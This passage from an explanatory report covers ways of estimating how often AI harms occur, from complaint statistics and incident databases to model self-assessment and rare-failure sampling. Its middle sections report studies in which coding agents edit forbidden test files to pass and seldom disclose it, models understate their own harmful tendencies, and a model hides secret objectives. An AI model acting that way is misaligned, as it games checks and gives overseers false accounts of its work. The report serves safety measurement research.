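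The method starts from the number of reports that we would expect if every product had the same mix of complaints. The coding agent has 1 in 21 of all complaints, so we would expect it to have 52/21 = 2.48 of the 52 deletion complaints and 1/21 = 0.048 of the single complaint about emailing a stranger. A simplified version of DuMouchel's estimate is

$$\frac{N + 1}{E + 1}$$

where $N$ is the actual number of reports and $E$ is the expected number.

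| Complaint about the coding agent | Reports | Expected | Raw ratio | Shrunken ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised deletion | 12 | 2.48 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| Emailing a stranger | 1 | 0.048 | 21 | 1.9 |

Shrinking the ratios moves the 12 deletions into first place, ahead of the single email, which had the highest raw ratio. DuMouchel's full method uses all the pairs of drugs and reactions in the database to estimate how much ratios usually vary, rather than fixing the added numbers at 1. It then reports a geometric mean of the plausible values for each pair.

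Researchers still use this method alongside simpler ratios. *Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome* applied four such measures to nearly 10 million vaccine reports and found that 26 vaccines exceeded the thresholds on all four. It listed those vaccines by number of reports "for presentation purposes only".

Shrinkage reduces the effect of chance but not of biased reporting. *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan* cites research showing that reporting bias can distort the empirical Bayes ratio too. If television coverage makes people report suicidal thoughts for one drug only, the bias doesn't cancel out, and with dozens of extra reports, the ratio shrinks very little. An AI company could reasonably use disproportionality to spot that a new model has an unusual share of complaints about deletions, but not to decide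 whether deletions are more common than harassment.

### Capture-recapture

We can estimate how many cases are missing from two overlapping lists, which we can't do with only one list. Ecologists use this method to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then check how many of the fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose users report 60 cases of a harm, a monitoring system independently finds 50, and 15 cases appear on both lists. The monitor found 15 of the 60 reported cases, or 25%. If it also finds 25% of the cases that nobody reported, its 50 cases are a quarter of the total, which must be 200. The general formula is

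$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{60 \times 50}{15} = 200$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the two lists and $m$ is the number of cases on both. The lists contain 95 different cases, so about 105 are missing.

Correcting for missing cases can change a comparison between groups. Researchers had estimated the yearly rate of ALS, a fatal nerve disease, at 0.57 per 100,000 among US military personnel deployed in the 1991 Gulf War and 0.38 among other personnel. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) estimated the cases missing from each group and raised the rates to 0.76 and 0.44. The lists had missed a larger share of the deployed cases, so the ratio between the groups rose from 1.5 to 1.7. The result depends on the model, however, and estimates of the number of deployed cases ranged from 40 to 53 across the study's six models.

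All these estimates rely on assumptions about how the lists are related. The simple formula assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make a case more or less likely to appear on the other. This is often doubtful for AI harms, because both users and monitors catch obvious failures more easily.

Suppose a harm has 200 cases, half of them obvious and half subtle. Users and the monitor each find 50% of the obvious cases and 10% of the subtle ones, so each list has 60 cases. The lists share 25 obvious cases and one subtle case. The formula estimates 60 × 60/26 = 138 cases, which is 31% too low. A second harm with 150 cases, all equally easy to find, would get a correct estimate of 150 and wrongly rank above the first.

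Dependence in the other direction makes the estimate too high. If users find 50% of one half of the cases and 10% of the other, and the monitor does the reverse, the lists share only 10 cases and the estimate is 360. This could happen if complaints come mostly from consumers while the monitor mostly covers business accounts. In general, the estimate is wrong by the factor

$$\frac{P(B)}{P(B \mid A)}$$

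where $P(B)$ is the chance that a case is on the second list and $P(B \mid A)$ is that chance for cases already on the first. Nobody can calculate this from the two lists alone, because $P(B)$ depends on the cases that neither list contains.

A test on AI agents shows that such errors can go unnoticed. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used capture-recapture to estimate how many of an agent's actions were missing from several incomplete logs, and compared the estimates with a separate ledger that held the true number. In the main experiment, Theodoro repeatedly shut down the components that passed on the logs. After Theodoro excluded 23 runs for data problems, the method's 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of the remaining 277. That result depended on a record of what the agent had changed by the end of the run. With only the two activity logs,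 the interval contained the true count in 10 of the 277 runs.

In simulations, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that the record of final changes couldn't show. The interval now contained the true count only 19% of the time, yet it was barely wider than before. Subtle AI harms could create the same problem if users and monitors tend to miss the same ones.

Matching cases between lists is another weak point. In one of Theodoro's settings, the intervals contained the true value 95% of the time when cases were matched by exact identifiers, and 40% of the time when actions were matched by what they did. A complaint made inside the product can include a conversation identifier, but an emailed complaint or a news story usually can't. False alarms can also inflate the estimate. If 20 of the monitor's 50 cases in the first example weren't real, the correct estimate would be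 60 × 30/15 = 120, not 200.

For the rarest harms, the overlap is too small to be useful. Suppose users report three cases and a monitor finds two. With no overlap, the simple formula divides by zero. Chapman's version for small counts avoids this:

$$\hat N = \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1} - 1$$

The estimate is 11 cases if the lists don't overlap, 5 if they share one case and 3 if they share two. A single match can therefore move a harm several places in the ranking.

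### What reaches an incident database

People outside AI companies rarely see user complaints, so they often turn to public databases of AI incidents. Two of the best known rely mainly on news reports. Volunteers submit articles to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide what to include. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses language models to sort news stories. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2026 the AI Incident Database contained 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor contained 9,218, plus 5,312 "hazards" that could have led to harm.

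Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it, and the report then has to reach the database and be judged in scope. Small differences at each filter multiply. A harm with a 50% chance of passing each filter will reach the database 1.6% of the time, about 240 times as often as a harm with a 20% chance.

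Incident databases can miss most cases of a harm. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that in 2025, chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage suicide or self-harm in about 4 million conversations with US users. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for that year. The OECD monitor had 77, but only three individual cases remained after the team removed duplicates and general articles.

The 4 million figure may be far too high, because it comes from applying failure rates in OpenAI's deliberately difficult test conversations to ordinary ones. Even if the true number were a hundred times lower, the AI Incident Database would have had only one entry for every 3,300 conversations with a failure.

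An entry isn't a consistent unit either. Some of the 12 entries describe one person's death, while others cover a pattern of behaviour. The team's software estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, and two entries accounted for nearly all of them. Self-harm could therefore rank near the bottom or the top of a list, depending on whether an analyst counted entries or harms.

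The two databases can also give very different counts for the same topic. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) found 600 incidents affecting US workers in the OECD monitor and 57 labour-related incidents in the AI Incident Database. The searches covered different periods and used different definitions, and 35% of the OECD incidents were future threats. If an analyst took the counts for different harms from different databases, the ranking could depend on which database supplied each count.

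News coverage favours certain kinds of harm. Richards, Benn and Zilka, in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), warn that the media tend to report surprising or controversial incidents, and that the AI Incident Database relies almost entirely on English-language coverage. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce a reportable event. None of the incidents it studied included a child's own account.

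*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, suggests that under-reporting in the AI Incident Database may be growing because routine failures attract less news coverage. A ranking based on these reports could therefore place a harm lower even as it becomes more common.

Companies could fill some of these gaps, but they have reasons not to. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that written records of harm could help people sue the company that keeps them. Many companies instead collect what he calls "incident analogues", such as complaints and bug reports.

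Mengesha and colleagues think that trends within one category are more reliable than raw counts, because a bias that stays constant cancels out when an analyst compares two years. This is plausible, but the bias may not stay constant. In the venlafaxine case, reporting rose thirteenfold within months. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), an OECD presentation, found that reported incidents in the OECD's data were rising but their share of all AI-related news events was stable, so more news about AI could explain the whole increase. Even a constant bias doesn't cancel out when an analyst compares two different harms.

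Incident databases can show that a harm has happened outside a test, establish a minimum number of cases, and describe consequences that a chat log doesn't show. Those details can help experts choose severity weights, but a team shouldn't multiply the weights by the database's counts. Journalists are more likely to cover a death than an insult, so the counts already partly reflect severity, and the team would be counting severity twice.

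## Can a model say which harms it is most prone to?

A model's answers about which harms it is likely to cause are a poor guide, although getting them takes seconds and requires no logs, complaints or test prompts. The answers seem to roughly match how AI systems behave in general but contain very little information about how the model differs from others, and they tend to make it look better than it is.

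"Self-assessment" can mean asking a model any of three questions. The answers to "What would you do?" and "What would AI systems in general do?" are both forecasts, the first about one model and the second about all of them. "Did you just do that?" is about something that has already happened, so an honest answer can help a team find cases but doesn't predict how many there will be.

Even if a model predicted its own behavior perfectly, its predictions would not show how many people attempt each harm, because a model normally has no record of its other conversations.

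### Predicting its own behaviour

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) is the most thorough test of whether models can predict their own behaviour. It tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve entries. Its nine evaluations covered behaviours such as lying under pressure, using forbidden tools and cheating for points, and each had between 7 and 33 conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, each condition was an academic subject, and the measured rate was how often the model dropped a correct answer when the user insisted on a wrong one.

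Blandfort and Pawar then used fifteen methods to predict which conditions had the highest rates. The table shows eight of these methods. The paper mainly uses Pearson's correlation, which compares the rates themselves, but the rank correlations are similar.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with measured rates | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer about itself, from a description | 0.04 | 0.06 |
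| Model's answer about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Model's choice between two described situations | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Model's answer about itself, with the exact test items | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Model's answer about AI agents in general, with the exact test items | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, with the exact test items | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Model's behaviour in newly generated scenarios | 0.14 | 0.13 |
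| Average of other models' measured rates | 0.53 | 0.48 |

A model's description of itself barely predicts where it misbehaves most (the correlation is 0.04). Showing the model the test items raises the correlation to 0.24, but this improvement doesn't come from special self-knowledge. Asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gives 0.28, and the difference is small enough to be chance.

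The average of other models' answers about *themselves* predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did. Part of this advantage probably comes from averaging, which smooths out individual mistakes. A more direct check compared each model's answers with every model's behaviour. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of other models.

Models didn't make good use of their own records either. When they saw their measured rates in some conditions and had to predict the rest, the correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same records, reached 0.28. Larger and newer models didn't describe themselves more accurately than smaller ones, though the study was too small to rule out a modest improvement.

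Generating new scenarios and watching what the model does usually worked worse than showing the model the test items. The exception was a set of extreme scenarios about blackmail, leaks and letting someone die, where it reached 0.56. The method's success depends on whether the new scenarios recreate whatever provokes the behaviour in the original test.

### The noise ceiling

A low correlation doesn't always mean a bad prediction, because even a perfect forecaster will seem to make mistakes if the measured rates are noisy. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated a *noise ceiling* for each model on each evaluation, which is the correlation a perfect forecaster would get. It is the square root of the correlation we would expect between two repeated measurements of the same rates. If the correlation between measurements were 0.64, the ceiling would be 0.8, and a forecast with a correlation of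 0.24 would reach 30% of the ceiling.

Models that saw the exact items and predicted their own behaviour reached a median of 27% of the ceiling. The average of other models' rates, used as the prediction, reached 69%, so noise explains little of the models' failure to predict themselves.

Blandfort and Pawar dropped 15 of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation because there was no reliable order to predict. In nine of the 15, the model never misbehaved. Most rare harms would be excluded for the same reason, so the results cover only behaviour common enough to measure. There is no obvious reason why models would predict their rarest failures any better.

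### Models flatter themselves unevenly

On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models estimated their own rates to be 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. They estimated their own rate of answering exam questions correctly to be 7 points higher.

These errors vary so much between behaviours that they can change the ranking of the harms. The table shows the average prediction minus the measured rate, in percentage points, when models worked from a description alone.

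| Behaviour | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Giving in to a user who is wrong | −8 | +5 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to gain points | −2 | +31 |
| Breaking an airline's policy for a customer | −12 | −5 |
| Using forbidden tools under pressure | −42 | −35 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 |
| Blackmail, leaks and letting someone die | −33 | −17 |

Suppose a model chooses wrong answers to earn points 45% of the time and uses forbidden tools equally often. If it made the average error for each behavior, it would estimate the first rate at 43% and the second at 3%. Asking it about AI agents in general wouldn't fix this, since its estimates would be 76% and 10%. The general question removes much of the model's bias in its own favor, but the average error is small partly because large overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

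The study's correlations measure how well models order conditions *within* one behaviour. A safety team wants to compare different harms, and these uneven errors would distort that comparison the most.

The errors also seem to grow when a behaviour sounds worse. In a separate test, Blandfort and Pawar told models exactly how the points evaluation worked, including that it counted deliberately wrong answers. One Gemini model's average prediction for itself fell from 75% to zero. If models underpredict serious harms the most, rankings based on their answers will place those harms too low, both by frequency and by expected harm.

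### Asking for a choice instead of a rate

Models did better when they had to choose which of two situations was more likely to make them misbehave than when they had to estimate a rate for each. On the forbidden-tools evaluation, every model estimated a rate of zero for every condition. These estimates produced no ranking, so the correlation counted as zero. Forced choices gave a correlation of 0.21.

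Blandfort and Pawar suggest that choosing between two situations lets the model avoid stating an incriminating number. Comparing them may also be easier than putting a percentage on one. But the choices probably reflect general knowledge too, since asking about AI agents in general also recovered some of the order.

Reluctance to admit to a behaviour doesn't fully explain the poor predictions. In a smaller test, models gave only the number of behaviours on a list that they would engage in, so they never had to admit to a particular one. Survey researchers use this method to ask people about embarrassing subjects. The resulting predictions had a correlation of 0.00 with behaviour.

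Asking a model to choose between two harms has another advantage when the harms are rare. The study asked for whole percentages, and 1% is 1,000 cases per 100,000 turns. That is about nine times the rate of sexual content, the most common of the nine ChatGPT harms with known rates, so a model that answered correctly would give zero for all nine. Counting how often the model picks each harm across pairs can still produce a ranking, although it doesn't show how far apart the rates are.

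### Training a model on its own record

If models can't predict their own rates, a developer could try to train them to do so. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models to predict how often they would answer yes to groups of questions, using each model's own earlier answers. Predictions improved on topics left out of the training. For Llama 3.3 70B, the correlation between its predictions and its actual tendency to answer yes rose from 0.46 to 0.93.

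But the training also changed how the models answered, so the records they learned from were partly out of date. The improvement didn't carry over consistently to other behaviours or to other ways of asking.

Another kind of training taught models to predict features of their next reply, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy at this rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation between its descriptions of itself and its measured behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar's tentative explanation is that a model can work out its reply to one prompt while processing that prompt, but no single calculation contains its average behaviour over thousands of situations. Training can make it memorise some of those averages, but this doesn't help with a harm that was missing from the training data.

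### What questionnaires show

Other studies have compared models' answers to personality questionnaires with their behavior. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) turned statements about empathy, assertiveness, impulsiveness and control of emotions into 2,262 requests for advice. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale. Yet in dilemmas where people disagreed about the best choice, most of the models recommended the impulsive option more than half the time.

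Taubenfeld and colleagues also checked whether, when a model agreed more strongly with one statement than another, its advice differed in the same way. This is closer to ranking harms, because it compares tendencies within one model. The relationship was inconsistent, and for several traits it was negative. They warn against treating the negative results as a stable pattern, so a team couldn't get a good ranking by reversing the model's answers.

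Questionnaires written for humans may suit models badly. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with 300 new statements about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests. The models answered consistently, but their answers had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of their behaviour. For caution, which human raters judged most reliably, the correlation was −0.14.

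Contreras also found that, on a trait that roughly means being a good assistant, models' ratings of themselves correlated at 0.53 with other models' judgements but only 0.18 with people's. A team that checked a model's account of itself against an AI grader could therefore find agreement that human labels wouldn't support.

### Models that know they have become worse

Evidence also suggests that models' descriptions of themselves can be partly accurate. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which can make a model harmful in unrelated ways. They then trained the models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the damage. Across 15 versions, the models' ratings of their own harmfulness had a rank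 correlation of 0.79 with the harmfulness of their replies.

This is a strong result, but detecting large differences between versions of a model is easier than ranking specific harms. Average harmfulness rose from 0.07 before training to 0.71 after the trivia training, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the models rated themselves on broad traits such as good or evil. A model could correctly report that it had become worse overall without being able to tell whether it was more prone to harassment or to fraud.

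The models' ratings of their own harmfulness were also too low after the repair. For the trivia models, average harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43, while their own ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.14. Part of that gap may be because the harmfulness score used the worst of ten replies to each prompt. A sudden rise in a model's rating of its own harmfulness would still be a good reason to investigate, but a low rating is weak evidence that the model is safe.

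### Admitting a failure afterwards

Reporting whether it just caused a harm should be easier for a model than predicting whether it would, because the evidence is available once the task is finished. However, the model may not report truthfully.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) gave coding agents 20 tasks in which one test contradicted the instructions. An agent could pass every test only by editing the test file, which the instructions prohibited, or by writing code that broke the specification. Each model attempted every task under six conditions, for 120 attempts per model. The two Claude models never cheated. The table shows the results for the other five.

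| Model | Attempts with cheating | Clear explanations to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 |

Ranking these models by their admissions would put Kimi first and Gemini last, although Gemini cheated most. The rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.67, which could be chance with only five models, but it shows how badly admissions can mislead. The cheating was rarely an oversight, since the agents identified the conflict in their reasoning in 97% of the attempts where they cheated.

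The models' forecasts of their own behavior were no better. Before the coding tasks, Ozer and Nti asked the models whether they would take shortcuts in 200 workplace dilemmas. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the shortcut. Across seven models and three levels of pressure, the rank correlation between stated willingness and actual cheating was 0.08.

Admissions can distort a ranking of harms in the same way as user reports, because an agent may admit some kinds of failure much more often than others. The number of admissions also depends on how they are defined. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, examined 681 runs in which agents had exploited one. In 59% of them, the agent named the shortcut or questioned the method's validity in its own text. But in 43% of all runs, the agent named the shortcut and presented it as a success. A monitor that looked only for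 expressions of doubt would have found about 17% of the cases.

Developers can train models to confess more often. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave GPT-4.1 secret objectives, such as sharing a user's location with an outsider, and told it to keep them hidden. Before any extra training, the model always denied having a secret objective when questioned. They then trained it on 770 short examples of answering factual questions and truthfully saying whether the answers were right. After this training, it confessed to its secret objectives almost every time, scoring 0.98 on a scale where 1 means no missed cases and no false confessions.

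The model's confessions reflected what it had been told to do, whether or not it had done it. It completed its secret objective between 45% and 100% of the time, depending on the task, so counting confessions would overstate some harms more than others.

False confessions occurred in 0–1% of cases in this study, which is excellent for questioning an agent already under suspicion. But in ordinary traffic, false confessions at even a 0.1% rate would far outnumber the real cases of a rare harm, just as a grader's false alarms can.

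Trained confessions may be more useful for finding new categories. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes small add-ons that train a model to report behaviour it picked up in training. Across seven planted behaviours and a control with none, the reports were right 66% of the time on average, compared with 39% for an earlier method. A team can use such a report to decide to write a new grader, but not to estimate how often the behaviour occurs.

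### How much weight the answers deserve

A team that wants a model's opinion should ask it which of two harms AI systems in general are more likely to cause, and show it examples of the requests involved. The team can ask several models the same question, but shouldn't treat their agreement as independent confirmation. Blandfort and Pawar found that, on an evaluation of discrimination, models' descriptions of themselves had an average correlation of 0.74 with one another and only 0.35 with the models' own behaviour.

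Measured rates from similar models deserve more weight than a model's own answers about which harms it is prone to. The most obvious rate to use is the previous model's, which ranked the nine ChatGPT harms well. Even the average rate across models from different companies had a correlation of 0.53 with a new model's behaviour, higher than any method that relied on asking a model.

The average of other models' rates is useful only where models misbehave in the same situations. For choosing wrong answers to gain points, the correlation was 0.89. For breaking the airline's policy, it was −0.09, and Blandfort and Pawar estimate that about 97% of the reliable variation in that behavior was specific to each model. Other models' rates would not give a useful ranking in such a case. The models' own predictions were hardly better, with a correlation of 0.11 even when they were given the exact test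 items.

If nobody has measured a harm in any model, a team that asks a model about it may get only a general opinion. The team can test that opinion by having models rank harms with known rates. Unpublished rates are better for this test because published ones may be in a model's training data.

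## Can failures too rare for any test set be estimated?

Researchers can estimate failure probabilities far too low for plain sampling to detect, although the estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. They can sample from an altered model that fails more often and correct for the change, or measure how failure rates vary across a few hundred prompts and extend the trend to many more. Both methods estimate how often a model fails on a given set of prompts, so a team ranking harms by incidence rate still has to find out how often users send such prompts.

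### Rare replies to the same prompt

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request thousands of times and then comply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. For each request, they first took one reply made up of the model's most likely words, then drew 10,000 random replies.

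| Model | Requests with a harmful single reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These percentages aren't failure rates, because a request counts once whether the model complies with it once or 5,000 times. To compare harms, we need the failure probability for each prompt, and estimating it by plain sampling takes many replies when failures are rare. With $N$ replies and a failure probability of $p$, the standard error is about $1/\sqrt{Np}$ of the true value. If $p$ is 1 in 10,000, getting the standard error down to 20% of the true value takes 250,000 replies to that one prompt.

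### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* makes failures more common and then corrects for having done so. A developer samples replies from a less safe variant of the model and gives each reply a weight, which is the probability that the original model would give that reply divided by the probability that the variant would. The estimated failure probability is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

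where $x_1,\dots,x_k$ are the replies sampled from the variant, $P$ and $Q$ are their probabilities under the original model and the variant, and $h$ is 1 if a grader labels the reply a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a prompt has only one harmful reply, A. The original model gives it with probability 0.0001 and the variant with probability 0.2, so each A has a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. A sample of 100 replies from the variant will contain about 20 As, which gives the correct estimate of 20 × 0.0005/100 = 0.0001. The standard error is about 20% of the estimate, so these 100 replies give as precise an estimate as 250,000 from the original model.

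Real savings are much smaller because the weights vary widely. A reply's weight is the product of one ratio for every token (a word or part of a word). For a reply of 500 tokens, the weight is 0.007 if the original model is 1% less likely than the variant to choose each token, and 145 if it is 1% more likely. A few replies with large weights can dominate the estimate.

Angell and colleagues found that importance sampling matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. For example, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies.

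This is good evidence about moderately rare failures but little evidence about the rarest ones. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 plain samples per prompt and left out every prompt with no failures in those samples. Even for prompts with one or two failures, the samples give only a rough rate. Some estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which no practical amount of sampling could confirm.

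### When the variant misses a way of failing

Importance sampling can give a badly wrong estimate if the variant rarely fails in one of the ways that the original model does. Suppose the original model in the example also gives a second harmful reply, B, 3 times in 10,000, so its total failure probability is 4 in 10,000. The variant gives A far more often than the original model, but gives B only once in 100,000.

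In 999 of every 1,000 tests with 100 replies each, B will not appear. The estimate will stay near 1 in 10,000, a quarter of the true value, and the 20 or so cases of A will make it look precise. In the remaining test, B appears with a weight of 30 and the estimate jumps to about 30%. The average over many tests is correct, but no single test comes close to the true value. If the variant can never produce B, the average is wrong too.

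Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* that covering every kind of failure generally requires the information that importance sampling is meant to provide. Angell and colleagues guard against part of the problem by mixing the original model's probabilities into the variant's. Any reply the original model can give then remains possible, but it may still be too rare to appear in 1,000 samples.

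Uneven coverage could put harms in the wrong order. A variant that readily complies with harmful requests might reproduce most of the ways a model can help with fraud but few of the ways it lies about its tools. The estimate for lying would then be too low, and more samples from the same variant might not reveal the error.

The grader's false alarms also remain, and for very rare failures they can still outnumber the real failures. People can remove them by reading the flagged replies, which is easier here because the variant produces plenty of real failures for comparison.

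### Searching for rare inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024) began this line of research in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated how often a random input would make a small model, with one, two or four layers, choose a particular token. To do this, they reweighted random inputs instead of random replies.

To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each of eight sources, such as random Spanish words or fragments of computer code. They then picked tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. Plain sampling would almost always have found nothing. Importance sampling gave the best estimates, ahead of methods that extrapolate from the model's internal calculations.

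Wu and Hilton note that any red-teaming method can become a form of importance sampling if one can calculate the weights. In principle, this would fix the main weakness of red-team results, because each successful attack would count in proportion to how likely a real user is to send it. The weights are easy to calculate for random strings of tokens, but for real messages a team would need an accurate model of what users type.

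Importance sampling also depends on finding at least one input that causes the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a kind of scrambled code, of its input. Finding an input that produces one particular code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested importance sampling on the same task and found that its estimates often fell to zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton's scoring system couldn't handle zeros, so they had adjusted each method's estimates using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a team estimating an unknown rate wouldn't have. When Parulekar and Liu scored the unadjusted estimates, penalizing overestimates and underestimates roughly equally,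 importance sampling no longer came first.

Their own method, a form of *multilevel splitting*, breaks a tiny probability into a product of larger ones. It starts with many internal states of the model, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats. If a tenth of the states are kept each round and it takes six rounds to reach the target, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or 1 in a million.

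This method had less overall bias than an older one that also used internal states, but its errors varied more from token to token. The older method tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, but its errors might matter less for ranking because a consistent overestimate leaves the order unchanged.

Neither method is ready for ranking harms, because a harmful reply is much more complicated than a single token. Angell and colleagues describe a concurrent framework by Dorman and others that samples whole replies, but its experiments measured the readability of simple stories.

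### Extrapolating from a less safe model

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri proposed another way to use a less safe variant. They blend the two models' scores for each next token, using a setting $\alpha$ that runs from 0 (the variant) to 1 (the original model). They found that the blended model complies with harmful requests less often as $\alpha$ rises, and that the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line once the rate is below 50%. They therefore measure the rate where compliance is still common and extend the line to $\alpha = 1$ to estimate the original model's rate.

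Suppose the blended model complies with a request 10% of the time at $\alpha = 0.4$ and 1% of the time at $\alpha = 0.6$. The rate falls tenfold for every 0.2, so extending that trend gives 0.01% at $\alpha = 1$. But if the team measures 2% instead of 1% at $\alpha = 0.6$, the prediction rises to 0.08%, eight times as high. With 100 replies at that setting, one extra compliant reply would make that difference. Pernice and Aranguri reduce this problem by measuring at steps of 0.05, which usually gives them more points to fit.

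Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, using 200 harmful requests and 100,000 replies to each as the ground truth. Among the requests that the model refused in all of 100 tries, they checked whether the method could pick out those it complied with at least once in 100,000. The method did this as well as plain sampling with up to 30 times as many replies. It also beat importance sampling, but for that comparison they used the less safe variant of the model as it was, while Angell and colleagues had tuned theirs to give more precise estimates.

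The test measured how often a request from the "sometimes complies" group got a higher estimate than one from the "never complies" group. Because it tests ordering, it is more relevant to ranking than most results in this field. But it doesn't show whether the method can tell a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000, and all the prompts were harmful requests to one model. Pernice and Aranguri warn that the straight-line pattern may not hold elsewhere. If it bends more for some harms than for others, the extrapolated order could be wrong.

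### Forecasting the worst prompt

An accurate estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to a whole harm category, because rewording a request can greatly change its failure probability. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 versions of each of 309 requests. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated failure probability was about 1 in 8 million in the original wording and 28% in the riskiest rewrite. Plain sampling confirmed that the rewrites with the highest estimates produced harmful replies sooner.

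A few wordings can account for nearly all of a category's failures. Suppose users word a request in 100 equally common ways, and the model fails one time in a million on 99 of them and one time in ten on the other. The average failure rate is 0.1%, almost all of it from one wording. A test of 50 randomly chosen messages would miss that wording 60% of the time.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such prompts before anyone sends them. They used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. The method measures the failure probability $p$ of each prompt in a test set and converts it to a score:

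$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

The score rises with $p$ and spreads out both very small probabilities and those close to 1. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts with a score above $\psi$. For many distributions, the logarithm of this share is close to a straight line among the highest scores:

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test set. In a deployment with $n$ prompts, the worst one should be near the score that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Setting $S = 1/n$ gives the forecast

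$$\hat Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

and the corresponding failure probability is $e^{-e^{-\hat Q(n)}}$.

Suppose a team tests 1,000 prompts. The worst has a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 and the tenth worst has 1 in 10,000. A line through these two points has $a = -8.0$ and $b = -22.4$, though the real method would use all ten scores. For 100,000 prompts, the forecast score is −1.36, so the team would expect the worst prompt to have a failure probability of about 2%, 20 times that of the worst prompt in its test set.

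### How accurate are the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues mainly tested their method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 prompts for each. They forecast the failure probability of the worst prompt from much smaller test sets. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

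The forecasts' average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders on average, or a factor of about 3,000.

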